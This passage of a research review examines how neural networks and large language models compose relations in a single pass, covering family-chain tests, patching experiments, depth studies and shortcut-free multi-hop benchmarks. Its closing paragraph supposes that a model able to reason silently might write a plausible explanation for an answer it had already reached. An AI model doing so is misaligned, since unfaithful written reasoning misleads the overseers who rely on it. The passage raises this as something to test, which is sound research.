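| Stella to Gregory | son | brother |
| Kenneth to Gregory | son | son |

The rule that a son's brother is a son is correct, and so is the answer, but Stella isn't Kenneth's son and Gregory isn't her brother.

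Mohsenvand calls this a reasoning shortcut. It differs from counting the word "son" because the block does compose two values. But those values aren't the relations between the people in the story, so the network reaches the answer without computing the sub-results the task requires. Asked how Stella is related to Kenneth, the network would give the wrong answer.

A network that used its own notation for relations consistently wouldn't be taking a shortcut. In the example, though, always reading "son" as "brother" would make a son's son a brother instead of a grandson, so the map's codes would have to vary to fit the story. Some of Mohsenvand's codes could be harmless synonyms, and some of the higher accuracy may come from better handling of uncertain readings. But a generally better reading should also have helped a version of the block that used yes-or-no bits instead of costs, and that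 version's accuracy fell slightly, to 33.5% and 31.5%.

A test on longer chains wouldn't have exposed the problem. On stories with ten links, training the map raised accuracy from 51% to 56% in one setting and from 48% to 55% in the other. Supervision like that of Altabaa and colleagues would discourage private codes, because it penalises wrong intermediate values even when the final answer is right. Without such supervision, researchers have to check the individual relations as well as the answers.

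## Relational chains inside pretrained language models

Researchers can't easily retrain a pretrained language model with one factor removed, as they can with a small network. Instead, they have to find questions that are hard to answer without composing relations, then study how the model's layers process them.

### Family chains, layer by layer

Curth and colleagues used the simplest stories that CLUTRR's generator can produce, with no irrelevant facts. Each story ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", and the model had to supply the next word. The answer was always one of 14 family words that the models could produce in a single step, which limited the test to single-pass reasoning. The researchers generated 100 stories for each length from two to ten links and tested open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

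In every model, the logit lens began to show family words about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, the right answer then began to emerge at the same layer for short and long chains, and accuracy was poor. In several larger models, including Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains. This could be because longer chains take more steps of composition, or because models reach answers to easier questions in earlier layers.

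The correct relation could sometimes be decoded from a model's intermediate layers but not from its final ones. On ten-link chains, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy at an intermediate layer but only 10% at the last one, where it often produced a blank line instead of a relation. Curth and colleagues suspect this is partly because the model's later training used a different prompt format.

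To follow one link through the network, they used a patching test much like the one Li and colleagues used on shuffles. They changed one relation word in a story, restored the original hidden state at one layer and one word, and measured how far this moved the model back towards its original answer:

recovery = (D<sub>restored</sub> − D<sub>changed</sub>) / (D<sub>original</sub> − D<sub>changed</sub>)

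D is how much higher the model scores its original answer than its new one. A recovery of 1 means the restored state fully brought back the original preference. Restoring the state at the changed word works in the early layers, until the word's information has moved elsewhere. Once that information has reached the last word, restoring the state there works instead.

In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at earlier layers. It also started to reach the last word earlier on average, but this second pattern disappeared when Curth and colleagues used more varied relations.

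The main patching experiments used stories in which every link was "brother" or "sister". The researchers changed one link to "father" or "mother" in the middle of the chain, or to "uncle" or "aunt" at either end. The correct answer always became "uncle" or "aunt", and a model could find it by detecting the one non-sibling word and taking the gender from the last link. The researchers also included stories where the model's answers were wrong, as long as the change altered its answer. These experiments therefore show when a stated link starts to influence other words, but not whether the model composes the links.

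### What fine-tuning changes

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories, in two ways. One was full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. The other was *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to some of them:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is one of the model's attention matrices, and A and B are thin matrices that together have far fewer parameters than W. The training stories in the main experiments had two to ten links. The researchers replaced names with labels such as "Person3" and shuffled the numbers in the labels so that the models couldn't memorise how particular people were related.

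| | LoRA on attention only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations at the training lengths | learned | learned |
| Chains of 11 to 15 links | no loss of accuracy | less accurate |
| General language ability | kept | lost |
| Correct answer emerges later for longer chains | no | yes, especially in larger models |
| More layers spent moving information between words for longer chains | yes | yes, with more layers used overall |

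The models that adapted their depth most clearly were therefore the ones that failed on longer chains. Curth and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning trained these models to use all their layers on stories of the training lengths, which left none for longer stories. Overfitting could also explain the failure, because the fine-tuning adjusted every weight over 20 passes through only 1,000 stories.

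LoRA's success on longer chains isn't strong evidence of a recursive algorithm either. The stories still covered only three generations, so many of the extra links had to be between siblings. Curth and colleagues warn that the longer stories may contain structural shortcuts. A model that added up generations and took the gender from the last word could do well on many of them.

The fine-tuned models began combining information before they reached the question. Information about earlier links appeared in the hidden states of later relation words, as it would if a model updated a running result. But the models paid less attention to "brother" and "sister" than to "father" and "uncle". They seem to have learned that a sibling link usually leaves the answer unchanged. This is true in these stories, and it would help a model whether it composed the links or skipped some of them.

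In the fully fine-tuned models, the last word finished receiving information from the final link first and from the opening link last. In the story about Kenneth and Juan, information from "brother" would finish arriving before information from "wife". A model that composed the links from right to left would show this order, but so would one that gathered separate cues from words further and further back. Curth and colleagues didn't look for an intermediate result such as "Jim is Kenneth's grandson" or swap one between stories. Their results show that how a model uses its depth can change with the length of the chain, but several algorithms could produce this.

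### Why earlier studies found no adaptation

Two earlier studies concluded that language models don't use more depth for harder problems. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time for the first part of a text and measured how much this changed the model's processing of later words. They summarised the results in a *depth score*, which averages the layer numbers after weighting each layer by its effect:

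d = Σ<sub>l</sub> l·e<sub>l</sub> / Σ<sub>l</sub> e<sub>l</sub>

Here e<sub>l</sub> is the effect of skipping layer *l*. If questions with more hops relied on later layers, d should rise with the number of hops. Csordás and colleagues found no such increase on factual questions with different numbers of hops or on maths problems of different difficulty, using 20 examples for each level.

Csordás and colleagues also erased one word's hidden state at a time, to find the layer at which the model no longer needed it. In an arithmetic problem, every number mattered until about the middle of the network, and numbers used in later steps didn't matter for longer than those used in earlier ones. They took this as a sign that the model wasn't composing sub-results. This is a reasonable test for step-by-step composition, but it could miss composition in pairs, because that method uses all the numbers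 in its first round.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured where a model switches from mostly erasing features of its hidden state to mostly strengthening them. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, the switch came at layer 43 for everyday sentence completion and layer 46 for both school and competition maths. Versions trained to write long chains of reasoning were no different in this respect. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures are unstable. For one small model, a logit-lens measure gave an effective depth of 1 on school maths, against 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

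The three studies measured different things:

| Study | What made a problem harder | What the researchers measured | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | more factual hops, or harder maths | how much skipping a layer affects later words | several positions in the answer |
| Hu and colleagues | a different benchmark | when layers switch from erasing to strengthening | averaged over the answer |
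| Curth and colleagues | more links in a family chain | when the answer appears and when a changed link takes effect | one answer word |

Averages over an answer can easily hide the extra work, because most words in a written solution to a hard maths problem may be no harder to produce than those in an easy solution. The model also makes a new pass through its layers for each word, so it can spread the extra work over a longer text. The depth score measures only the effect on later words, so it would also miss extra composition at the last word of the question that affected only the next word of the answer.

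The disagreement also depends on how the models were trained. Csordás and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on maths problems used more depth for deeper steps, while a fine-tuned Llama model mostly did not. They suggested that fine-tuning might not be enough to change how a pretrained model uses its layers. Curth and colleagues showed that full fine-tuning can sometimes be enough, though their models were much smaller and lost their general language ability in the process.

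### Removing answers that a model could guess

In family stories, the prompt states every link. Other questions require a model to recall the links from its training, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States. But a model could answer correctly without recalling the year, because Johansson's name often appears near "United States" or because the United States is a common guess.

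Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test called SOCRATES to rule out answers reached through shortcuts. They couldn't see most models' training data, so they searched about 4.8 billion public documents and removed any question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document. They also removed questions with an obvious bridge entity, such as the country of the University of Washington.

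They then filtered the questions separately for each model. They discarded a question as guessable if the model still answered it correctly when "the person" replaced a name in the prompt. They also discarded cases where the model wrote the bridge entity before the answer. Of the remaining questions for which a model knew both facts, they counted how many it could answer directly.

GPT-4o answered 7.6% of these questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.4%. On a similar set of questions without the precautions, scores were about three times as high on average. An earlier dataset of questions about celebrities would have been even easier to answer from associations, because 85% of its question subjects appeared with the answer in at least one document of a single public corpus.

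The low averages hide a large difference between kinds of bridge entity:

| Model | Bridge entity is a country | Bridge entity is a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% |

About 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge entity, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on those questions. Before filtering for each model, only 166 questions have a country as the bridge entity, so the high scores for countries come from a small set.

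Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training texts more often present facts about countries together or in combination. This would fit the experiments of Wang, Karmim and their colleagues, in which small networks could combine facts only if those facts had already appeared in composed examples during training. But a year may also be a less distinctive bridge than a country, because it is connected to many unrelated events.

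Yang and colleagues could check every text OLMo 7B had been trained on, because its training data is public. They found 110 cases where the model could recall both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered the combined question correctly in 13 of them, and in 12 of these it learned the separate facts first. The starting entity and the answer had never appeared together in training, so the model couldn't have memorised a direct association from one text. Pretraining can therefore produce some single-pass composition, though it rarely did in this model.

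### When the bridge entity comes too late

A model may know both facts needed to answer a two-step question and still fail because it finds the first answer in a layer too late to look up the second. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Llama and Pythia models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters, using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". It excluded questions that a model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer".

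The entity in a hidden state was identified with *Patchscopes*, which inserts the state into a second prompt designed to make the model name and describe an entity. When the models answered correctly, the bridge entity could usually be found at the end of the song title in early layers, and the answer appeared at the last word of the question in later layers. In LLaMA 2 13B, the bridge entity was found at layer 7.7 on average and the answer at layer 16.9.

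Patchscopes can find names that the logit lens misses, but it also runs the hidden state through more of the model. If the state stored "performer" and "Imagine" without yet combining them, the second run might be what retrieves John Lennon. The original run may therefore resolve the bridge entity at a later layer than the Patchscopes results suggest. Powerful probes have the same problem.

The order is also less clear at the last word of the question. In three of the four Llama models, the answer appeared there at an earlier average layer than the bridge entity did. In Llama 3 70B, the averages were layer 30.7 for the answer and layer 35.2 for the bridge entity. Each average includes only the cases where the method found that entity, so the two may cover different questions. Even so, they give reason not to expect the bridge entity to appear before the answer at the same position. The second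 lookup may use information from the earlier position without first writing a readable copy of the bridge entity at the last word.

Biran and colleagues tested their explanation for failures by *back-patching*. They took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it into an earlier layer at the same word, and ran the model onward from there. If a model had identified John Lennon too late, this would let the layers that store facts about him use that result. At least one such move produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, depending on the model and word.

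This result supports the idea that the right fact was sometimes in the wrong layers. It probably overstates how often this caused the errors, because Biran and colleagues counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 possible pairs. The direct evidence that the bridge entity appeared too late is also mixed. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. In LLaMA 2 13B and the smaller Pythia model, it appeared slightly earlier when the model was wrong.

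### Relations that form a loop

Some questions require a model to combine a link stated in the prompt with one it has to recall. Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2024) generated such questions for the *Generalized Associative Recall* test in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*. In a simple example, the model reads that John has an apple and Mary has a dog, then has to complete "So Mary has a kind of". It has to match "Mary" to the right statement, take "dog" from it and recall that a dog is an animal.

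Ni and colleagues describe this as a loop from Mary in the question to Mary in the list, then to the dog, then to "animal", which completes the sentence about Mary. They made the questions harder by replacing simple matches with other relations and by adding negation. For instance, the model may be told that a biro belongs to Frida Kahlo and a telephone to Meryl Streep, and then asked for the use of the thing that "the artist" does not have. It has to identify the artist, exclude her biro and recall what a telephone is for.

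The test contains 384 kinds of task, half of which ask for a word and half for yes or no. GPT-4 averaged 71.5%, but guessing alone would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. When both relations were more than simple matches and the question also contained a negation, even GPT-4 got less than 40%. Larger Llama models did better overall, but size helped more on the simple component tasks than on the hardest combinations. These models are now several generations old, so we can learn less about current systems from their scores than from the mechanism that Ni and colleagues found.

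They traced the mechanism in Vicuna-33B, a fine-tuned Llama model with 60 layers. In one type of problem, the prompt states that Sarah is slow, Donna is rational and Steven is selfless, and asks whether Steven is altruistic. The model's main circuit for such questions works roughly like this:

- Attention heads bring the statement about Steven to both "Steven" and "altruistic" in the question, using the relation between "selfless" and "altruistic" for the second.
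- Heads in layer 14 compare the information at the two words. If it matches, they add a signal for "true".
- For a false statement, other heads bring a different pair, such as Donna and "rational", to the last word. Heads in layers 14 and 15 respond to the mismatch with a signal for "false".
- A later part of the network, around layer 36, turns the signal into "yes" or "no".

Ni and colleagues found the same "true" heads in tasks that required a word instead of a yes-or-no answer. In these tasks, the heads responded to the solved example in the prompt, which helped the model process the new question. Intervening on the heads significantly affected performance, so the model uses the value that can be read from them.

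The circuit combines two relations by checking whether they agree, much as the hidden units in Stander's account of permutation networks check for the same intermediate position. It doesn't need to derive a new relation and pass it to another composition step. Ni and colleagues also chose eight tasks that Vicuna-33B could solve well and simplified the circuits to their main branches. The circuit therefore explains some successes on two-step problems, but it doesn't explain the failures on harder ones or show that the model could handle a third step.

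### Longer chains in a frontier model

Recent models can answer much longer questions without writing any reasoning. Rohan Subramani tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions soon after Astra's release in September 2026. He told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported that they used no reasoning tokens.

One group of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to a capital city's international airport. Each row of the table puts one more lookup at the start of the question:

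| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, to find its farthest-downstream capital | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, to find the river | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, to find Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Astra can surely recall where Einstein was born, so the fall from 62% to 20% looks like a difficulty with combining the facts. The falling scores are also evidence against the simple shortcut of guessing the inventor from the end of the question alone, which might work because few inventors have an airport named after them. With that shortcut, accuracy wouldn't depend so much on the starting point.

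Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. He presents this as an informal test. He asked each question 20 or 50 times, so the percentages measure how reliably a model answers that question, not how well it would do on a large sample of different questions.

Astra did better still on n-hop lookup, a more abstract task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a run from 7 September 2026 in which Astra got all 1,000 questions right, with chains of up to ten hops and no reasoning tokens. This rules out a general inability to follow long chains in a single response, but it doesn't identify the method. A transformer could double its reach at each layer, which by the formula of Sanford and colleagues takes only five layers for ten hops, but a large model may also have enough layers to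 go one hop at a time. Success on chains doesn't extend to every problem that involves many relations, since the same model solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles without written reasoning.

The run also tested whether extra text containing no reasoning would help Astra. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its accuracy on competition maths from 77% to about 89%. The numbers give the network more positions to compute with, like the register tokens in the tree-climbing network, although they can't hold written sub-results. Scores on n-hop lookup were already perfect, so the test couldn't show whether the numbers also help with chains.

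Astra may not be a standard transformer. According to Fortune (2026), the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, as looped transformers do. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use. If the report is right, Astra runs part of its network more than once when it answers without written steps, and the comparison with Sol isn't between two ordinary stacks of layers.

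Subramani suggests that repeated layers let a model retrieve a fact, return to the early layers and retrieve another. This would do automatically what Biran and colleagues did by back-patching, and the model would not need a second copy of each fact. But nobody has published a test that turns the repetition off in Astra. Sebastian Raschka points out that repeated layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would also have more. Astra's size, training data and training method could all have contributed to the improvement.

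### Composing in writing

If a model finds the bridge entity too late, writing out the steps can solve the problem. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* also uses the question about "Imagine" as an example. Once the model has written "John Lennon", it can look up his spouse in its early layers, even if it first found his name in a late one.

Writing out intermediate steps greatly improved the accuracy of the models that Yang and colleagues tested. GPT-4o answered 92.8% of SOCRATES questions correctly with written steps, compared with 7.6% without them. The type of bridge entity also mattered much less when models wrote out the steps, and larger models gained far more from doing so. There were almost no questions that a model answered correctly without written steps but incorrectly with them.

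Training a model to write long chains of reasoning greatly improves its problem solving, but Hu and colleagues found that it doesn't increase the depth the model uses for each word. Csordás and colleagues add that writing a word forces the model to make a definite choice, which can remove small errors, as the discrete states did in Altabaa's looped networks. But a written word holds less information than a hidden state, so the model can't easily pass on several possibilities at once.

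Models still have trouble with longer chains when they write out their reasoning, and some reasoning models ran out of space on relational tests. But running out of space is little evidence of whether a model can compose two relations, because every step may have been correct until the text ended.

A correct written chain also doesn't prove that the answer came from it. A researcher can test this by changing a step. Suppose a model has written that Jim is Kenneth's grandson, and the researcher replaces "grandson" with "nephew" before letting it continue. If the model relies on that sentence, it should conclude that Juan is Kenneth's nephew. If it still answers "grandson", it may have worked out the answer in its hidden states or gone back to the story and corrected the mistake. Removing the story from the prompt after the change would help distinguish these explanations.

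Russin and colleagues came close to this test when they disabled attention heads in Qwen3-32B, and they showed that at least some of what the model retrieved while writing its steps affected its answer. The test is more important for a model like Astra. GPT-4o could rarely have answered a SOCRATES question without its written steps, but a model that can combine four or five facts without writing steps might write a correct explanation for an answer it already had.
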